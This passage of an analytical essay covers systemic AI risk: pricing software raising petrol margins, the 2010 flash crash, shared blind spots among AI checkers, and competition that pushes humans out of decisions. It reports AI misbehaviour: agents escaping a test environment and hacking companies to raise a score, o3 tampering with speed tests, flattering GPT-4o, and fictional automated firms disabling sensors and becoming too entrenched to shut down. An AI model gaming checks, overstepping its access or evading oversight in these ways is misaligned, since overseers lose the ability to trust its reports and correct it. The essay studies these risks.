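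Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers relied on differences in how widely each brand had adopted the software, assuming that headquarters influence their stations' decisions. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none had. If a station's margin were 10 cents a litre, drivers would pay about 4 cents more per litre. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors had estimated 9% overall, and 28% in areas with two stations where both adopted, so the size of the effect is less certain than its pattern.

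Stations without local competitors saw no such rise. That counts against the explanation that the software just predicts demand better, since a lone station would benefit from better predictions too. Stations in fully automated areas also became quicker to match a rival's price cut. Still, the researchers couldn't inspect the software or tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If the stations did, their common supplier might have coordinated them, which would be a different problem from separate programs learning to coordinate.

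### The crash of 6 May 2010

A chain reaction can do damage in minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

In September 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported that markets were already nervous about European debt when an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tracking the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

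High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the fund's contracts and soon began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program treated this activity as a sign that the market could absorb more, so it sold faster.

A simple model shows how strong this feedback could be. Let $V_0$ be the ordinary volume per minute, $s_t$ the number of contracts the program sells in minute $t$, and $k$ the number of trades each of those contracts sets off. Then

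$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(V_0 + k s_t).$$

If each contract changes hands five times, the program ends up selling about 1.8 times as fast as it would without the feedback. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, the selling accelerates without limit. The real market was more complicated, but the model shows why tying sales to a fixed share of volume was a poor safeguard when the program's own sales added to that volume.

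The fall then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved strangely, which protected each firm but left the market with few buyers. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

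The exchange that ran the futures market disputed how much the fund's program had mattered. Not all of the trading was harmless, either. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation. But the pauses by individual firms help explain why buyers vanished from so many other markets, which deceptive orders in one market don't explain.

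Within weeks, regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares, and later added limits on how far a price could move. These safeguards can also interact badly. On 24 August 2015, they caused nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder to value funds whose shares had stopped trading. Even so, the five-second pause in 2010 helped because people had decided in advance when trading should stop.

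### Services with the same blind spots

Services can fail together without reacting to one another. For example, AI systems that check each other's work may share a blind spot. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5% will, which is about fifty times as many.

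Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports on a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The largest and most accurate models made the most similar errors, and choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem.

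This figure measures how often two models make the *same* error when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it can't simply go into the calculation above. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so three similar but excellent checkers may miss less than three different but mediocre ones. The more worrying consequence of shared errors is that when three systems give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation, and the people who rely on them have no obvious reason to investigate.

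Gradient Institute recommends mixing different models, adding human reviewers and fixed rules, and treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or unfamiliar question as a warning sign.

### Markets and teams of AI agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked about their services and paid, while businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. The best models got customers close to the best possible result when search worked ideally, but they did much worse as the market grew.

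Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. Each customer might still get an acceptable dinner, so no single purchase would look like a failure. But in a real market of this kind, a restaurant would gain more from a faster agent than from better food, and the selection pressure described earlier could spread that priority to its rivals. The experiment used invented businesses and didn't follow them long enough to test this. The operator of a real market could weaken the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute before showing any.

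Agents that work as a team for one client can also fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied more than 1,600 records of such teams and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that the seven systems in that study failed on 41 to 87% of tasks. The most common problem, repeating steps already taken, accounted for 15.7% of failures. Adding a check on the overall objective improved success by 15.6%.

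Those failure rates are weaker evidence about interaction than they might seem. Only about a third of the failures are classed as problems between agents, and the largest group within that third consists of agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning. Excluding that group, the share is about 19%. Many of the other failures come from badly designed roles or poor checking, so many of the parts were not working as intended. Models have also improved a great deal since the study.

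MAS-FIRE, a test from February 2026, comes closer to showing harm from agents that each do their job. It introduced faults into teams of agents, in one case by telling an agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. According to Meiklejohn, teams using GPT-5 withstood this fault only 6.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for teams using the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed instructions more strictly, including the bad ones. Teams that passed work from one agent to the next in sequence were especially vulnerable, while teams that reviewed their work coped much better.

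*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The paper covers the easiest case, in which one organisation controls every agent. For example, a company might use separate agents to hire staff, give them access to computers and set up their pay. If the first agent makes a mistake, the others can act on it before anyone notices. The company can at least test all three together and change any of them, which is not possible for services owned by competitors.

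### Correcting harm when the parts work

Competition law has trouble with sellers that coordinate without an agreement. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities usually look for communication between competitors, so a company that independently adopts pricing software breaks no law in most countries, even if prices rise. One proposed remedy is to test pricing programs against simulated rivals before companies use them, and reject any that punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that this test could miss programs that keep prices high without effective threats. Regulators could test for high prices directly, but they would need to know the competitive price.

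Asking a language model whether it would collude is not a reliable way to find out. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no, but agents running on GPT-4 had reached high prices in their experiments. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", which places responsibility on the companies that use such agents.

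Authorities have had more success where software pools competitors' private data. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and in November 2025 proposed a settlement that would restrict its use of such data. The fall from 22% to 7% that Keppo and colleagues found when one agent had less data supports this approach, though their agents sold goods in a simulation. Keppo and colleagues also suggest keeping a variety of pricing systems in a market, since different kinds of program coordinate less easily.

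People's ability to correct these harms depends partly on who benefits from them. Almost everyone in the stock market wanted to prevent crashes like the one in 2010, and new rules followed within weeks. Petrol stations gain from high margins, so drivers have to rely on regulators. People worked out what had happened in both cases, and German lawmakers could still change the rules for petrol stations if voters wanted cheaper fuel, so neither case shows that humans have lost the ability to steer the future. Such interactions would threaten that ability more if their effects were hard to see, or if people depended so heavily on the services that they couldn't switch them off. Researchers could measure the problem in German petrol because the law requires stations to report their prices, but few other markets have such a complete public record.

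## Competition that rewards removing humans from decisions

After the 2010 flash crash, people at exchanges and regulators worked out what had happened and changed the rules. Competition could make such corrections harder by pushing people in these roles out of decisions. If firms that let AI decide do better than firms that wait for a person, firms have a reason to remove people one job at a time, and states may do the same with officials and military officers.

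### Processes that run whoever carries them out

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, illustrates agent-agnostic processes with a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead and choose the route at different times, but the group still arrives. The process is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who does which part.

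Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend from going to a restaurant with a group may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend to leave the others.

Critch expects a robust process to have a control loop that keeps it on track. In an economy, competition can be that control loop. Firms that produce faster and more cheaply grow while slower ones shrink, and it makes little difference which firm finds the faster method first. Critch advises against treating the process as an agent, and he doesn't think all such processes are bad. For example, he supports a proposal for a market in which regulators compete to find ways of controlling AI risks.

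Adding a human to such a process may not change its result. Critch imagines two countries that each threaten total retaliation if attacked and use AI to watch the other's weapons. In one version, the AI retaliates automatically. In the other, it alerts officers who have public orders to retaliate. A false alarm starts the same war in both versions, because the officers only do what the policy already prescribes. But real officers have sometimes refused to play their part. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one.

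### The Production Web

Critch's main example is a story in which several companies begin selling management software that reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that rely heavily on it gain an advantage, so the others have to do the same, and some even replace their chief executives with it.

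The most automated firms can make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One firm develops software that can do engineering work, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, most firms in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous payments.

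Regulators then fall behind. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the payment records they relied on. Courts can do little, because competition law targets harm to consumers and the firms supply plenty of cheap goods. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the web benefits people or only keeps them content. By the time people agree that it works against their interests, they depend on it for basic needs and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen until humans die out.

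In Critch's second version of the story, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, some banks automate themselves and keep handling the money, while governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the web and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. People call for a shutdown, but governments find they would have to fight a civil war to achieve it.

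In a fourth, much faster version, a company releases free bargaining software, and developers use it to build organisations that run without managers. Dozens of these organisations exist after 60 days. By the end of the first year, they are building 100,000 free houses a day, so most people are delighted and governments are slow to object.

The versions differ in the order of events, the role of banks and governments, and the speed, but in all of them competition to produce leads to more automation and less human control. Critch concludes that people can predict this trend without knowing which jobs AI will take first, and that they could change it by reducing the competitive pressure.

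Critch chose the ending of all four versions of the story, so they don't count as four separate pieces of evidence. Besides competition, the ending assumes that the firms' goals can drift away from what people want, since he describes their true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned in training for productive business. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that loyal automated firms would keep serving their owners. Another reader thought the essay was a distraction because, in their view, the biggest dangers still come from AI agents. The middle of the story matters more for human steering than its end, because people can no longer stop the web long before it threatens their lives.

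### The ascended economy and structural risk

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had earlier imagined an economy that drifts away from human control until it has no connection with people. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots. An automated fund buys its shares, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each change is good for profits, but together they leave the company serving almost no human purpose.

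Alexander also describes two companies that could do without human customers. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel, so they could trade with each other forever. He doubts this would happen except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people own the original shares, so every chain of companies should ultimately serve what somebody wants.

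Alexander worries more about errors that multiply along a long supply chain. If each of a hundred companies met 99% of the next one's needs, the chain would meet only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the final customers' needs. Real supply chains do much better because customers refuse to pay for the wrong product, but that correction weakens as human customers make up a smaller share of demand. Alexander didn't expect this future because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge before such an economy had time to develop.

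Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, place this kind of danger in a broader category they call "structural risk". Discussions of AI risk usually concern misuse by bad people or accidents in faulty systems, where changing one person or machine could prevent the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped to start the war even though the trains worked as intended. Historians still dispute how much this mattered.

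Most accidents also have some structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore warns that "structural risk" has vague boundaries if it means risks in which such causes are especially important.

### The argument in four premises

The argument behind these accounts has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations gain an advantage by removing humans from decisions.
2. The advantage compounds, so these organisations keep outgrowing the others.
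3. No organisation can opt out alone without losing its place to rivals.
4. No authority stops them all.
5. Organisations that have removed humans from decisions therefore end up with most of the economy, and with much of the power that comes with it.

The argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power. If a premise is only partly true, the change would be slower or affect only some industries.

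### Whether removing humans pays

The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect an advantage from removing humans from decisions. Motors replaced human muscles, and the telegraph and its successors made human minds more useful by bringing them information. AI replaces human minds, threatening the jobs of people who receive information over a network, apply their experience and send instructions to others, which is much of what managers and officials do. Myerson expects cheaper administration to favour larger organisations run by fewer people. This is weaker than the claim that competition rewards removing humans altogether, since a few people would still be in charge.

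Human oversight can also be worth its cost. Suppose that checking an AI system's decisions costs a company 3% of its revenue, and that without these checks the company has a 1 in 50 chance each year of an error that costs it two years' revenue. The expected loss is 4% of revenue a year, so the checks pay for themselves. If better AI cuts the chance to 1 in 100, the expected loss falls to 2%, and the company saves money by dropping the checks. The company will count only the losses it bears, so if half the damage falls on strangers who can't sue, it will save money by dropping the checks before the AI has improved that much.

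Competition can make people weigh these risks badly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and later sold the business, so removing the safeguard gave it no advantage in the end.

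Aviation shows that fierce competition and safety can go together. American airlines have competed hard on fares since deregulation in 1978, and flying has become much safer over the same period. Crashes are public and frighten customers away from the whole industry, investigators publish their causes, and regulators must certify every aircraft design. Critch cites Hunt (2020) on industries where competition raises standards, and accepts that the effects of competition will probably vary by industry.

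Pressure from customers and regulators to keep products safe has failed even in aviation. Boeing designed the 737 MAX while Airbus was winning orders for a rival aircraft, and gave it software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Regulators then forced a correction by keeping it grounded for many months and requiring Boeing to change the software. AI services that gradually reduce human control might never cause anything as visible as a crash, so customers and regulators would have less reason to react.

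Another weakness in the premise, according to a reviewer of Critch's essay, is that the stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change, although big companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel. Critch's argument requires only some firms to automate, but how fast the others must follow depends on how much the first ones gain.

### Whether the advantage compounds

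Suppose automated firms produce 1% of an economy's output and grow by 20% a year, while all other firms grow by 5%. The automated firms reach half of total output when

$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{1.20}{1.05}\right)^t = 1, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.20/1.05)} \approx 34 \text{ years}.$$

For much of that time, the change would be easy to overlook. The automated firms' share is still below 4% after ten years and about 13% after twenty, then reaches 50% in another fourteen or so. The other firms' output also keeps growing, to more than five times its starting level. People could lose most of their relative influence over the economy while becoming much richer, which would make it hard to organise opposition.

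If a rule cuts the automated firms' growth to 10% a year, they take about 99 years to reach half of output. The rule slows the trend without reversing it, which gives people 64 more years to evaluate it and change course.

These results hold only if the automated firms keep growing faster than the others. Automation might instead bring a single large gain. If the automated firms tripled their output once and then grew at the same rate as everyone else, their share would rise from 1% to about 3% and stay there. Twenty per cent a year is also very fast growth to sustain for 34 years. It would multiply the firms' output by about 500, and shortages of energy, land or customers might slow them well before then.

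However, the example assumes that firms never switch groups. In Critch's story, ordinary firms buy the management software and automate themselves, so the automated share could grow much faster than if new firms had to build factories. The premise is most plausible for AI that helps improve AI, because each gain speeds up the next, so the companies that develop AI are an important test of the argument.

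### Whether anyone can hold out alone

In the growth example, a firm that refuses to automate shrinks by 12.5% relative to an automated rival each year, since $1.05/1.20 = 0.875$. The firm could withstand one year of this, but it would have about half its original relative size after five years and a ruinous 7% or so after twenty.

AI developers behaved in 2026 much as this would suggest. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own, a decision its critics were citing in November, according to The Next Web. Yet in June the company argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The company also disclosed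 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that had 1,171 signatures at one count and gained more later. It said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the underlying difficulty a giant collective action problem.

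*Coordinated Pausing* had earlier proposed a joint pause for AI developers. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Signatures are evidence of what well-informed people believe, but they don't show what would happen to a company that stopped. Companies also have an interest in believing that stopping alone would be useless. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on technology companies that say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

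In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. About six weeks after revealing the incident, the company released GPT-6 Astra and was still among the leaders. The strict version of the premise, that any pause means defeat, is therefore false. But a short pause after an embarrassing accident doesn't show that a company could hold back for years, and OpenAI's rivals had the same reason to be careful that month.

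Axios compares the developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. If the signers mean what they wrote, their situation may be more hopeful. Suppose a company values slowing down together at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2 and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks its only rival will slow down with probability $p$, then slowing down is worth $4p$ to it, and racing is worth

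$$3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p.$$

The company does better to slow down once $p$, the probability that its rival will also slow down, is above two thirds. In this game, a reliable way to verify what rivals are doing could be enough to make slowing down the better choice. But the company needs more confidence in each rival as the number of rivals grows. With five rivals who decide independently, any of whom could spoil the result by racing, it would have to be about 92% sure that each one will slow down.

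If the company values racing alone at 5, it is in a true prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust will make it slow down, but a penalty of more than 2 points for racing will. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the fourth, because an authority that can impose such a penalty also removes the disadvantage of holding out.

### Whether an authority can stop it

Within a country, law can bind all rivals at once. A carmaker that must fit seat belts is at no disadvantage to domestic competitors that must fit them too. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle to such domestic rules is usually regulators' lack of money and expertise.

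The problem is harder between countries because they have no authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American defence official, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An adversary could reason the same way. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied this logic to AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

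A rule that doesn't cover every firm can lose most of its effect. In the growth example, a rule that cuts all automated firms' growth to 10% adds 64 years to the time they take to reach half of output. If half of those firms are in countries without the rule and keep growing at 20%, the delay is only about five years. This is the danger in the third version of the Production Web, where countries compete by relaxing their rules.

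Rival states have sometimes agreed on limits anyway. Besides the Montreal Protocol, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to restrict missile defences. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. Such agreements require a shared definition of the problem, a way to check compliance and a credible punishment for cheating.

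AI development had little of this in 2026. In July, employees of AI companies asked the government for help. On 3 September, the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, which third parties could verify (Bores et al., *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The sponsors still wanted governments to act, but thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments were moving.

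The federal government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The agreement, which President Trump called "morally binding", refers only vaguely to future laws. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

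The Accord has since become more specific. In October a federal task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The deadlines make broken promises easier to spot, but the agreement is still voluntary and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

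The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November, covers more countries but not the most important ones, the United States and China. It says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is close to the third premise. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed and promised ways to shut their systems down. Google and Meta didn't sign, and the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks enforcement power.

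The fourth premise has held so far for the pace of AI development, because no authority has limited it, although that does not show that none could. The American government has the power to regulate the companies that signed its Accord, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. A few companies lead AI development and many of their senior people want help with slowing down, which makes the pace easier to limit, but rivalry between the United States and China makes it harder. Governments could require human decisions in hospitals, courts or banks with much less fear of losing to a foreign power, although they would have to supervise thousands of organisations.

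Regulators would also have to look beyond individual AI systems. The Accord's auditors are supposed to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and the management software in Critch's story could pass that test in its early years because it makes firms more profitable. To detect the process he describes, regulators would have to track how many important decisions people still make across a whole industry, and whether firms that keep people in those decisions are falling behind their competitors.

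## Whether services that obey their users add up to human control

An audit of one AI service can check whether it does what its user asks. Even if every service passed, humans could fail to steer the future. Users may ask for something other than what they want, usually because what they want is hard to measure. And services that give each user what they want may together produce a result that the users would have rejected if they had decided together.

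### Measurable aims

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) illustrates the problem of measurement with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob figure out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good.

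People have always found it easier to pursue aims they can measure than aims they can't. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can if it has a way to score them. Companies, police forces and governments will therefore rely on *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as profit for value to customers and a low number of complaints for safety. At first, better scores will mean better results. Eventually, Christiano argues, companies will make most of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police will reduce complaints by suppressing them.

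Suppose a city with 1,000 crimes a year asks an AI service to reduce reported crime. The number of reported crimes is $R = Cq$, where $C$ is the number of actual crimes and $q$ is the share that people report. The service could choose among these strategies:

| Strategy | Actual crimes | Share reported | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Add patrols | 800 | 50% | 400 |
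| Make the reporting form longer | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Cut patrols and discourage complaints | 1,100 | 20% | 220 |

A city might ask a service to minimize reported crime. If the service can only decide whether to add patrols, it will add them, and crime will fall by a fifth. If it can also change forms and officers' instructions, it will cut patrols and discourage complaints. This does exactly what the city asked and produces the fewest reports, but it also results in the most crime. Reported crime is a good proxy only when the service has few options, because patrols can prevent only so much crime, while the share of crimes that people report can fall almost to zero.

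The city could survey a sample of residents about the crimes they have suffered, as the United States already does nationally. That would expose the trick with the forms. But if the city then scores the service on the survey, the service can improve its score by finding out what makes residents forget or play down those crimes.

Christiano expects people to keep up for some time by recognising such tricks, improving the proxies and banning the worst methods. This would get harder as systems became more complex, because people would need AI to design the corrections and would have to judge that AI by some measurable result too. Many people really would be getting richer, so even well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

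A later story by Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), follows these corrections through several rounds. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report income that doesn't exist. People respond by penalising any gain that later turns out to be fraudulent, auditing the auditors and installing many more sensors. These fixes work, but the economy changes so fast that people can soon judge factories, investments and treaties only by their results. Eventually they can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Some AI auditors report that all is well, and others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand.

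The story ends in catastrophe, when machines disable the sensors or feed them false inputs to keep every report perfect. Christiano assumed for the story that alignment was harder than he expected, and he regards every machine in it as misaligned. He has also said that catastrophic versions of the argument about proxies involve power-seeking by misaligned AI, because such power-seeking is the main thing that would stop people from correcting course. Neither text therefore shows that obedient services would cause a permanent loss of control. But the argument matters even without the catastrophe, because people can't steer the future without knowing whether their institutions work.

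### Feeds and ratings

Social media companies have long used AI to optimise a proxy, ranking posts partly by engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified angry and hostile political posts compared with a chronological feed, although users did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected.

People engage with the posts near the top of a ranking, and their engagement helps decide what appears there next. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested this feedback loop in controlled experiments. Rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

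The effect of real feeds on people's views is less clear. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. These users saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Platforms could ask users what they want to see. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young American adults design news feeds for imagined people based on stated values. It concluded that ranking by stated preferences could complement ranking by engagement and make feeds more satisfying. Participants' comments suggested that platforms keep using engagement measures because these suit the platforms' incentives, rather than because they reflect what users value. If so, the ranking already works as the platforms intend.

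Even a protest by users can look like success to the platform. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a platform whose payoff is total engagement,

$$U = \sum_{u}\sum_{i} |\tilde r_{u,i}|,$$

where $\tilde r_{u,i}$ is the engagement that user $u$ shows with item $i$. Users in the model can act together to promote certain content by showing preferences that differ from their real ones. Under the model's assumptions, this gives the platform a higher payoff than truthful behaviour would. The platform then has no reason to resist the campaign, which is good for its organisers. But a platform that watches only total engagement would also miss the fact that its users were unhappy enough to organise one.

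Language models have had similar problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. People corrected this quickly because flattery is easy to recognise. Bad advice that users like would also earn good ratings, but it is harder to detect.

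### Asking for the real aim

Older programs needed a number to optimise, but the city can now tell a service built on a language model to prevent crime without discouraging reports, and the service will understand. Christiano's argument predates models that could do this, so people may no longer need the proxies.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tried a version of this idea. Its system lets people set sliders for how much weight their feed should give to different values, then reorders the posts without considering engagement. But it could only reorder posts that the platform's feed had supplied, so engagement had already influenced the selection. The study also notes that what people want to see may differ from their personal values, so even asking them directly can produce another proxy.

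A service can also identify its user's aim without pursuing it. In June 2025, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the way a test measured a program's speed. When METR asked the model ten times whether such cheating fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. This is probably because developers train such models on automatically scored tasks, which reward a high score however the model gets it.

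Being able to state an aim in words is therefore an advance, but developers still have to train models to pursue that aim, and someone has to check the results. AI can help with the checking, since one model can look for signs that people were discouraged from filing complaints while another runs the police service. Christiano's argument gets stronger the longer failures take to show up, so it is strongest for aims such as helping people vote wisely or improving how a country is governed, where nobody can judge success for years.

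### Whether a loyal firm would act against its owners

In 2021, Christiano and Critch discussed whether humans would be safe if developers solved this problem and every service pursued what its own user really wanted. They started from Critch's story of the Production Web, in which automated firms stop serving people.

Christiano asked what the firms in the story do with their wealth. Competition would also lead a firm loyal to its shareholders to automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but that doesn't explain why a firm would stop passing the proceeds to its owners, or let them run out of food and oxygen. A loyal automated chief executive would at least tell the board what was going wrong. Christiano concluded that the firms in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that making each AI system do what its own user wants would prevent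 the disaster.

Critch replied that the problem starts with the board's instructions. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board often, which keeps its decisions close to what the directors want but slows the company down. The directors then tell the executive to act without the meetings. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and in this account each board knowingly gives up some alignment to stay competitive.

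Christiano considers such an executive clearly misaligned, because it keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want. Another participant suspected that the two disagreed about how much work the meetings would take. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and the solution is to reduce the pressure to skip the meetings. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, the system was seriously misaligned from the start.

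Consulting people can slow a firm's growth much more than benefiting them does. For example, if an automated firm that could grow by 20% a year, as in the earlier growth example, gives its owners 1% of its wealth every year, after 34 years it will still be about 71% as large as a rival that gives nothing, since $0.99^{34} \approx 0.71$. Christiano is therefore right that firms can do a lot to benefit people and still compete. But if waiting for human decisions cuts the firm's growth to 5%, after 34 years it will be only about 1% as large as its rival. Loyal firms could therefore keep making their owners richer while competition led them to stop involving those owners in decisions.

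Loyalty to shareholders is also ambiguous, because the share price is another proxy for their interests. One participant pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the area where a shareholder lives, or by making its customers dependent and then exploiting them, even if some of them own its shares. An investor with shares in two rivals can also lose money when one destroys the other.

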